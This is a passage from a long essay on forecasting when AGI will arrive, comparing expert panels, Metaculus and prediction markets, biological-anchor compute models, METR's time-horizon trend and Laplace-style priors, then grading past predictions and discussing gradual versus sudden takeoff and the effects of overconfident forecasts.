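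A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, found a subtler problem in a different LEAP question. The institute had asked what percentage of panelists would choose each of three scenarios, "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" progress, as the best match for reality in 2030. It then reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. But someone who is certain that 60% of the panel will choose "slow" would answer 60%, even though she is certain that "slow" will be the most popular choice. The institute promised to correct its description of the results, but if this point is right, the answers still wouldn't be probabilities.

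On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, anyone can enter a probability distribution as a forecast. The site combines the entries and scores forecasters once a question is settled. Sarma and colleagues report that the site's median forecast for the arrival of AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) adds that forecasters on the site then gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029.

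The 24 years between Metaculus's 2033 and LEAP's 2057 could reflect different targets rather than disagreement about AI. A forecasting site needs a target that someone can check, usually a few specific tests, and a system can pass those tests but still do accounting worse than a good accountant. Sarma and colleagues say that Metaculus's criteria set a lower bar than many definitions of AGI and that this probably makes its dates earlier.

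Prediction markets have the same problem, although traders bet real money. A contract that pays $1 if an event happens and sells for 40 cents implies a chance of about 40%. In January 2026 traders on Kalshi gave OpenAI a 40% chance of achieving AGI by 2030, according to TechBullion. Metaculus's two figures imply only about a 30% chance that *any* company would achieve it by then. The two estimates can't both be right if they use the same definition of AGI, because OpenAI can't be more likely to succeed than all companies together. Traders on Polymarket, meanwhile, gave AGI by 2027 a 9% chance.

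Markets are also less accurate for distant dates, because traders have to tie up their money. Suppose a contract on AGI by 2040 sells for 50 cents and a trader is sure that the true chance is 60%. She can expect to make 20%, but she may have to wait fourteen years, which works out to about 1.3% a year. Government bonds would pay her more, so she has no reason to correct the price. When few people trade, someone with a stake in an AI company can also move the price with little money.

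People who favour these methods point to their good calibration on short, clearly worded questions. That is evidence in the methods' favour, but it may not carry over to AGI. In one tournament, superforecasters and specialists debated AI risk for months and still disagreed substantially. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress more than the experts had.

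### Counting the brain's computations

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published the most influential forecast based on computing power. She asked when someone could afford enough computation to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her method is known as biological anchors and works roughly like this:

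1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does. Her central figure was about 10¹⁵ operations a second.
2. Use biology to guess how much computation it would take to train a comparable AI. One anchor is a brain's activity between birth and adulthood, about a billion seconds, which comes to 10²⁴ operations. Another is all the computation done by nervous systems over the whole of evolution, about 10⁴¹. Others lie between the two.
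3. Give each anchor a weight. This produces a probability distribution over the amount of computation required.
4. Project how much computation the biggest developer could afford each year, given the price of chips, improvements in algorithms and willingness to spend.
5. For each year, add up the probability of all the requirements that the developer could meet by then.

The median was about 2050, with a good deal of probability in the 2030s and 2040s. At the time Metaculus users were saying 2070.

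The anchors span 17 factors of ten, and the number of years that represents depends on step 4. The computation used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. At fivefold growth, a factor of ten takes 17 months, so the whole span takes about 24 years. But companies can't increase their spending at that rate for long. If growth fell to 1.5 times a year, a factor of ten would take almost six years and the whole span would take nearly a century. Sarma and colleagues note that modest changes in the biological estimates can move the forecast by decades.

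Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs doesn't help you estimate how much the other needs. He pointed out that a brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody thinks AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. In his view, how much computation AGI requires depends on which algorithms people have found, and we can't learn that from biology. He added that the robotics researcher Hans Moravec had used a similar method in 1988 and got a date of about 2010.

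Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, replied that the anchors were meant to set bounds on the date, not to pinpoint it. If evolution produced human intelligence by blind trial and error, a designer with as much computation and some foresight should be able to do it. This is a decent argument that the computation required is finite, and it's hard to be sure, given this argument, that AGI is centuries away. But it does little to support the 2050 estimate. To get that date, Cotra had to decide how much weight each anchor deserved, and Yudkowsky's objection to those weights seems to me largely correct. A reader who starts with different weights has little reason to change them after seeing the calculation.

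Updates since 2020 have moved the forecast dates earlier, mainly because algorithms improved and spending grew faster than the original report assumed. Sarma and colleagues cite recalculations, based on newer trends, that give central estimates of around 2030.

Forecasters have since kept using computing trends but mostly stopped using the brain as the endpoint. Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy uses estimates of how easily AI can replace human researchers, how fast hardware gets cheaper and how fast training gets more efficient to calculate the time between AI that slightly speeds up research and AI that can replace researchers completely. Under a wide range of assumptions, this takes a few years, not decades. The AI Futures Project's model measures progress by METR's time horizon, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the eight-value model by one of METR's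 researchers as a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's model. These models start from what AI systems can do, but they add new uncertain inputs, above all the rate at which AI takes over research tasks.

### Extending METR's trend

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Staff first pay skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and record how long each takes. Then they give the same tasks to an AI agent, six times each, and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

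chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and k describes how quickly the AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and k is 1, the AI has an 80% chance of completing a 2-hour task, a 50% chance for an 8-hour task and a 20% chance for a 32-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 2 hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against misreading time horizons. A horizon of 8 hours refers to tasks that take people 8 hours, and the AI usually works several times faster. Its chance of success on tasks of that length is even on average, but varies from task to task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks close to that length, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The people in the comparison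 are also new to each task, so an employee who knows the project would often be much quicker.

METR plots each leading model's time horizon against its release date and fits an exponential curve. It revised the set of tasks in January 2026, and *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares the results before and after the revision.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
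| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is a weak test of the revision because METR reused the old measurements for the earliest models. In the second row, the doubling time fell by a fifth although nothing about AI had changed. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. The 95% intervals for the second row, 129 to 211 days and 107 to 161, overlap, but the doubling time depends partly on which tasks METR chose.

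METR's test also has too few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. When a model solves nearly every task, METR can't tell whether it is slightly or vastly better than the hardest one requires. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR labelled all measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

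METR responded in November with longer and more open-ended tasks, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

The calculation starts from 40 hours in November 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is fifty times as long, or 5.6 doublings. The table gives the dates for reaching that and two other targets at the recent and long-run doubling times.

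| Target | Doublings | Every 3.6 months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A working month | 2.1 | mid-2027 | end of 2027 |
| A working year | 5.6 | mid-2028 | late 2029 |
| Ten working years | 9.0 | mid-2029 | late 2031 |

The two columns differ by about six months for the first target and by more than two years for the last. A forecaster can get a distribution by drawing the doubling time, starting point and target at random many times, much as AI 2027's forecasters did.

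The choice of what to measure can matter more than any of this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's kind of curve to those figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, which is a doubling every five months. If that rate continued from October, the horizon would reach a working year in late 2030, a year after the slower date in the table.

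This is my rough calculation from two pairs of numbers, and OpenAI estimated both the lengths and the success rates. But a difference as large as two hours against forty is hard to explain by noise. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that automatically marked tests favour tidy tasks and that the gap between tests and real work is widening. In the figures above, the gap widened by about half over those seven months.

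METR has found the same weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project still calls the time horizon "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". That may well be true, since scores on most other tests can't go above 100%. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no measure of AI ability has equal steps, so a straight line on METR's chart, like a steady rise in chess ratings, doesn't prove that ability grows steadily. But a forecast doesn't need equal steps. It only needs the line to stay straight until it reaches the target, and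 METR's results so far don't guarantee that for tasks longer than any it has tested.

### Starting from ignorance

In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson asked when someone should expect AGI if they knew how long AI research had gone on without producing it, but knew almost nothing about the technology. He called the result a semi-informative prior.

The idea comes from a rule by the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If something has failed to happen in n trials, its chance of happening on the next one is 1/(n + 2) by this rule. AI became a field in 1956, so by the end of 2026 it has had 70 years without AGI. Counting each year as a trial, the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1/72, or 1.4%. The chance within the next k years is k/(n + k + 1), which for the ten years to 2036 is 10/81, or 12%.

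Laplace's rule implies that in 1956 AGI had a 50% chance of arriving the following year, which is absurd. Davidson therefore replaced it with a more general version in which the forecaster chooses the chance for the first year. He thought about 1 in 300 was reasonable, after considering how often ambitious research programmes succeed.

| AGI by the end of | Laplace's rule | First-year chance of 1 in 300 |
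|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 12% | 3% |
| 2050 | 25% | 6% |
| 2100 | 51% | 17% |

Davidson also considered counting each 1% increase in the total research ever done on AI as one trial, instead of each year. A field whose total grows by 10% a year then gets almost ten trials a year, which raises the chance of early success. Taking such variations together, he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

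Davidson intended the prior as a starting point, to be updated with what people have learned about AI since the field began in 1956. Someone who watches AI write most of a company's code shouldn't reason as if she knew only that date. Suppose she thinks today's AI systems are ten times as likely to exist in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. Laplace's 12% then becomes 58%, and the 3% in the other column becomes about 21%. The factor of ten is invented, but the example shows that two people who agree about the evidence can still reach very different probabilities if they start from different priors.

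The method is more useful as a check on extreme views. A person who gives AGI a 0.1% chance this century needs strong reasons for going so far below both columns, and one who gives it a 95% chance by 2030 needs evidence strong enough to overcome a starting point of a few per cent.

### What the methods have in common

Sarma and colleagues reviewed all these methods except the last. Language models drafted most of their report, and the researchers directed and checked the work. They rate trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals and specific dates as weak ones. They also rate the shift toward earlier dates highly, because surveys, markets and models all show it. They use "robustness" to mean a signal's consistency and its independence from other signals, and they stress that it doesn't measure accuracy.

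I doubt that the methods are as independent as that rating implies. LEAP asks its panel to forecast METR's time horizon, the AI Futures Project builds its model on the same measure, and Metaculus users can read both groups' work. If METR's tasks make AI look more capable than it is, all of these forecasts will be too early. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes.

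AGI hasn't arrived, so nobody can check any of the methods against the outcome. AI researchers have no special training in forecasting, superforecasters lack expertise in AI, and there is no evidence on whose answers deserve more weight. Other teams have rarely tried to reproduce the influential models or check their code for errors.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law began as an observation about chips and became a target, since chipmakers knew they would fall behind their competitors if they missed it. A forecast of AGI by 2030 might similarly attract the investment that makes it come true, or alarm governments into preventing it. None of the methods above accounts for this effect.

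### Combining forecasts

Forecasts should be combined only if they are about the same event. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists inside a company, people use it widely, and it visibly changes the economy. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who sees no large effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different stages. The average of their dates would not be a meaningful forecast of either stage.

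Once the forecasts are for the same event, it's better to average their probabilities than their dates. The invented example below is for a single milestone, with weights of 40%, 40% and 20%.

| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend model (40%) | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Expert panel (40%) | 8% | 22% | 54% |
| Starting from ignorance (20%) | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| Combined | 27% | 42% | 59% |

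The combined forecast gives a 50% chance of arrival by around 2050. Quoting only that date would leave out the 27% chance of arrival by 2030, which comes almost entirely from the trend model. The weights are judgements, so a careful forecaster publishes them and shows how the forecast changes when they do. If the trend model had a weight of 20% and the panel 60%, the chance of arrival by 2030 would fall to 17%.

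Even a mixture of models covers only those that somebody thought of. Forecasters can allow for unknown errors by looking at how much past corrections have moved their dates. If a model's own spread has a standard deviation of four years, and corrections have typically moved its date by three, the combined standard deviation is √(16 + 9), or five years. The extra width belongs on both sides of the forecast, because a mistake in a model can make its date too late as well as too early. Forecasters who want to seem cautious tend to add it only to the later side.

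A forecast should also state its conditions. The AI Impacts survey asks researchers to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", and the AI Futures Project's November forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2032 a 60% chance without a slowdown and 20% with one, and thinks there is a 30% chance of a slowdown. Her overall forecast is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. Readers who see only the 60% may mistake it for her overall forecast, and those who see only the 48% can't tell how much of her doubt is about technology and how much is about politics.

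The 60% and the 20% don't quite measure the effect of slowing down. Governments are most likely to step in when AI is advancing fast, so the futures with a slowdown may be ones in which AGI was already close. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* discusses this difference between conditional and causal forecasts. It also reports that AI forecasting systems now match or beat the best people on ordinary questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions.

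Finally, forecasters should update on a schedule as well as after big news. Otherwise they tend to revise only after dramatic events and forget that a quiet year is also evidence. The schedule has to suit how fast the subject changes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee describes making forecasts when the longest measured time horizon was about five hours and the long-run trend pointed to just under 20 hours by the end of 2026. A month later, the employee already felt that the forecasts for software were much too conservative.

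With each update, a forecaster should state how much of the change comes from new evidence, the passage of time and mistakes in the earlier forecast. If the forecaster in the last example lowers her 48% to 35% because a government has announced a slowdown, her method may be fine, but if she does so because she found an error in her spreadsheet, she should also widen her next range.

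## Whose forecasts have come closer?

In 1965, the year Good described the intelligence explosion, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. By 1985 AI programs could configure computer orders and suggest diagnoses for some infections, but they couldn't do most ordinary jobs. Good had called an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century "more probable than not". He was wrong too, but much less so because he was less confident. If Simon's wording amounts to 95% and Good's to 60%, their Brier scores are 0.90 and 0.36, where lower is better.

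Simon had made a similar mistake in 1958, when he and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would become world chess champion within ten years. It took thirty-nine years. Simon's dates were wrong, but a computer did eventually win, and machines may yet do all human work.

### Dates for human-level AI

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so that forecast could still prove right. His essay begins with a bolder claim, that people would have the technical means to create such intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. No machine yet surpasses people at every intellectual activity.

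Vinge's "surprise" could be read as a 5% chance that the event would come before his 25-year window and a 5% chance that it would come later or never, with the other 90% spread evenly over the window. At the end of 2026, about 14 of those 90 points are left for 2027 to 2030, and 5 for later or never. Anyone who still holds the forecast therefore has to put about 74% on those four years, which is much bolder than the 14% it gave them in 1993.

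Kurzweil predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and whether he is right may depend on the test's rules. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, people chatted for five minutes with both a person and GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model told to play a character. They took the model for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet on his prediction with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor requires two-hour interviews. His date for the Singularity, 2045, is still nineteen years away.

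In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to 1950. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. They found no tendency for people to expect AI just before their own deaths, a pattern that would have supported Carrico's suspicion that longing drives these forecasts. They also reported that experts' dates looked much like amateurs'. AI Impacts later traced that result to a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The often repeated claim that experts are no better than anyone else at predicting when AI will arrive has therefore lost its main support.

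Every AGI forecast whose date has passed was too early. This would be true even if forecasters were too late as often as too early, because until AGI arrives, the only forecasts anyone can check are those whose dates have passed, such as AGI by 2000. A forecast of AGI in 2060 may turn out to be too late, but nobody can check it yet.

Bold predictions about narrower things can fail or succeed sooner. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five settled predictions, of which four had missed:

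- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025.
- Musk had expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Altman had expected AI agents to join the workforce that year.

The one successful prediction was that AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the world's leading school mathematics competition.

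### Forecasts with numbers attached

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI scores on four tests. One was MATH, a collection of problems from school competitions, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025. The score in June 2022 was 50.3%, just below their forecast for 2025. The gain since August 2021 was about seven and a half times what they had expected.

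According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt himself were the best calibrated in the contest, and Hypermind's superforecasters had guessed too low by the widest margins. By the second year, machine-learning researchers had improved, while the superforecasters were still guessing too low. On one of the four tests, which measured how well models resist images altered to fool them, models improved more slowly than the forecasters had expected.

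In a larger tournament in 2022, 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, including AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions that now have answers. For four of these questions, about AI, it gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

| What AI did | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
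|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The same forecasters were far too optimistic about green technology. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured only 0.01 million. They also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 (superforecasters) or $3.50 (experts) a kilogram, but it cost $7.50. The forecasters therefore underestimated progress in software but overestimated it for equipment that has to be built and sold at a profit.

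More recent forecasts come from the LEAP panel, which began in 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own LEAP forecasts and other people's. The table shows his figures, except for the last row, which comes from Murphy and colleagues.

| Question | Typical forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | under 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
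| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | under 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | passed in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
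| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 60% (experts) | solved in September 2026 |

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar reward. OpenAI's systems solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The experts who said 60% get a respectable Brier score of 0.16 on the question as asked, although the answer came fourteen years before the deadline. The AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 did worse, with a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of that kind. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

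Todd blames his misses partly on hedging. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one. That was reasonable at the time, but it made his forecasts much too slow. His intervals still contained the actual result in three of the five cases he could judge.

Forecasters did not always guess too low. In a survey taken around the start of 2025, people predicted how well AI would do on several tests by the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecasts were about right for FrontierMath and for METR's research engineering tasks, and fairly close for two tests of computer use and programming. On Cybench, a hacking test, the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had reasoned from how hard that test looked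 instead of extending the existing trend.

The cautious forecasts about the economy have held up. Most LEAP forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Company leaders were the main group to expect too much, though Todd thinks they did so only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months. Amodei's forecast about code fits that rule fairly well, since AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026.

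AI 2027, which many readers considered the most extreme of the recent forecasts, has been more accurate than most of the cautious ones. In its scenario, the largest AI company earns at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026. Anthropic's actual rate that month was about $65 billion. The AI Futures Project estimates that events overall have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, but it is assessing its own forecast, and the scenario's hardest predictions are for 2027.

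### Confident denials

In April 2025 a post on the Effective Altruism Forum stated, without giving a probability, that AGI would neither exist nor be imminent on 1 January 2030. The first of its many reasons was that leading models did badly on ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2, sets of visual puzzles that people find easy. At the time no model had reached 5% on ARC-AGI-2. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on it, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test.

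In the discussion below the post, its author had said that a high score on the puzzles would not make a system AGI but would count as some progress towards it, and that low scores for several more years would mean progress was slow. Scores stayed low for about nineteen months, which is shorter than the period the author said would indicate slow progress.

The post also claimed that most experts put AGI 50 or 100 years away. In the latest survey at the time, by Grace and colleagues, this matched the answers to only one of the two wordings of the question. Experts who were asked the other wording gave even odds by 2047, which was then 22 years away.

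Other reasons have held up better, especially the observation that AI had barely affected productivity across the economy. The prediction may well come true. In early 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2029, which implies a 75% chance that the post is right that it won't. But the post's flat denial makes no allowance for the other 25%, and nobody has said how to tell in 2030 whether AGI is "imminent". Like Carrico's 2013 remark about piles of sand, the denial could turn out right even though much of the argument for it has failed.

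Some denials have proved wrong. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the coming advances in mathematics. Todd recalls that Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Fourteen months later, AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

### The speed-up of 2026

People who study AI's effect on research for a living also guessed too low. Earlier in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* estimated that AI was making engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only about 1.15 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, these figures imply that engineering accounted for about a third of the work. Ryan Greenblatt expected an overall speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and METR's own team did not expect substantial acceleration, according to Zvi Mowshowitz.

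METR then estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Even if AI accounted for only half of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed at 1.5 times its old pace without AI, so AI was making it about 1.33 times as fast. That is just above Greenblatt's range, though his forecast could still be right if the low end of METR's range is correct.

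Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) identifies one source of error. Its author had thought AI could handle tasks about four times as long as METR's tests suggested when the results were easy to check. The real factor seemed to be about twenty, and possibly over a hundred. The author had also expected progress in 2026 to be a bit slower than in 2025, but now expected it to be considerably faster. The author noticed the mistake before METR's report, by watching what the models could do.

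*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, describes a similar experience. At the start of 2026 the employee expected AI agents to succeed half the time, at the end of the year, on tasks that take a person 24 hours. But in February Claude Opus 4.6 at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's tests that take a person more than eight hours. By November the best models could do tasks on METR's new tests that take a person about a working week.

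Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised, because staff at the AI companies had been saying much the same thing for months. Those staff had a financial stake in it, so outsiders had some reason to discount what they said, but in this case outsiders discounted it too much.

### What a track record can show

People remember Simon's prediction because it failed so badly. An unremarkable forecast that came true in 1990 is unlikely to be on anyone's list. AI Forecast Ledger deliberately collects "the loudest public predictions", so its one success in five is weak evidence of how often Amodei or Altman is right.

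AI tests also have a selection problem. Researchers tend to build tests that current models fail but later ones might pass, and companies then train their models to do better on them, so forecasts about these tests will tend to look too low. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, write that capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect, but they also note that progress on the original ARC-AGI puzzles was slow from 2020 to 2024. A 2020 forecast that those puzzles would be solved quickly would have looked wrong for four years.

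The four AI questions in the 2022 tournament are also closely related, because the same improvements in language models helped with all four. If the questions were independent, multiplying the probabilities in each column of the table would favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. If the four results were effectively one event, the averages would favour the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. Across all the questions with answers, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

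Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the rule either. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that many questions suited the rule, because they concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't occur. The finding is still evidence against overriding a trend on a hunch, as some experts did with Cybench.

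Scoring well on a test is also different from doing useful work. AI 2027 implied that by July 2026 the best models would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person 11 hours. Naam compares this with OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, where the length at 80% success was about 15 minutes, one forty-fourth as long, though he warns that the two sets of tasks are different. Even so, AI 2027 looks nearly on schedule if judged by revenue and test scores, and far behind if judged by the research that AI completes alone.

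None of this carries over easily to an intelligence explosion. The organisers of the 2022 tournament had hoped that people who were accurate about the next few years would share a view of the long run, but they found no significant correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk. Forecasts of an explosion are also usually conditional on AI taking over AI research. That has not happened yet, so these conditional forecasts remain untested, including Good's 1965 claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

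More of the tournament's questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence*, will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has said so, the result will favour the experts by nine to one; if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to one, which would be very weak evidence that they are better forecasters.

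### Gradual or sudden?

In 2007 Yudkowsky sorted believers in a singularity into three schools. Kurzweil's school expects progress to follow smooth exponential curves that allow fairly precise predictions. Vinge's school holds that nobody can foresee what greater-than-human minds will do. Yudkowsky's school, which he shared with Good, expects each improvement in intelligence to trigger more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction. *Which singularity schools plus the no singularity school was right?* argues that the first two have proved more accurate than Yudkowsky's. Progress came from steady growth in money and computing power, and models that crossed a threshold became able to do one more kind of task rather than everything at once.

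Commenters replied that this verdict was premature. One pointed out that there had been no singularity of any kind. Another said that the important threshold is AI improving itself without human researchers, and that no public model had reached it. The post also argued that any takeover by AI would take several years because of the energy computers need. A critic objected that the physical limits on computation are so far above today's machines that they rule out almost nothing.

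The commenters are right that the chain reaction is untested, but the dispute also covered the years leading up to it. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky thought that one small project might pull far ahead of the rest of the world through a few insights. Instead, several very large companies have improved their models step by step and sold each version. Even the jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview in early 2026, one of the biggest so far, packed only about six months of progress at the earlier rate into two months.

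Steady progress can still look sudden on a single test. If a model's odds of solving a typical problem double every four months, its score takes about 14 months to climb from 1% to 10%, then about 13 months to climb from 10% to 50%. The score would look nearly flat for more than a year and then jump, though the rate of improvement never changed. Todd admits he hadn't fully appreciated this when he made his early forecasts. It probably explains some of the surprise over ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath.

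But people who expected gradual change often expected it to be slow as well, and their forecasts of its speed have done badly. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of its four measures of capability, and Christiano, the best-known defender of gradual progress, says he kept expecting too little. His 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" made the gradual view testable by predicting that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. If an explosion in 2027 or 2028 doubled it within a year, there would have been no time for a four-year doubling first, and his prediction would be wrong however smooth progress had looked until then.

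## What harm can overconfident forecasts do, and how can one plan without certainty?

Governments, companies and donors have to act on AI forecasts long before anyone can know whether they are right. Critics argue that confident predictions of an intelligence explosion do harm in the meantime by drawing attention away from problems AI already causes and encouraging a race to build it. If the predicted dates pass without one, people may also stop listening to warnings.

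### Attention and present harms

Carrico complained that superlative talk deranges urgent public debate. But in his 2007 article for IEET, he wrote that idealised visions of the future were probably harmless, and could be great fun, unless people mistook them for science or for democratic debate.

Two years later a panel of leading AI researchers made a milder complaint. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, had asked them to consider the long-term effects of their work. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported that the public, science-fiction writers and futurists tended to dwell on radical outcomes and overlook more practical opportunities and problems. The panel wanted more work on privacy, on who is liable when an autonomous system makes a serious mistake, and on malicious software that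 could learn about its victims. Thorstad begins his article with the panel's complaint and suggests concentrating on biased systems, opaque decisions and disrupted labour markets.

The charge that warnings of existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms is plausible, because people can attend to only so much. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI threatening humanity's survival. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants rated what AI could do in the first experiment, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter in the second, and all three in the third.

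The items about human survival made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same items affected ratings of present harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the items had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

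| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
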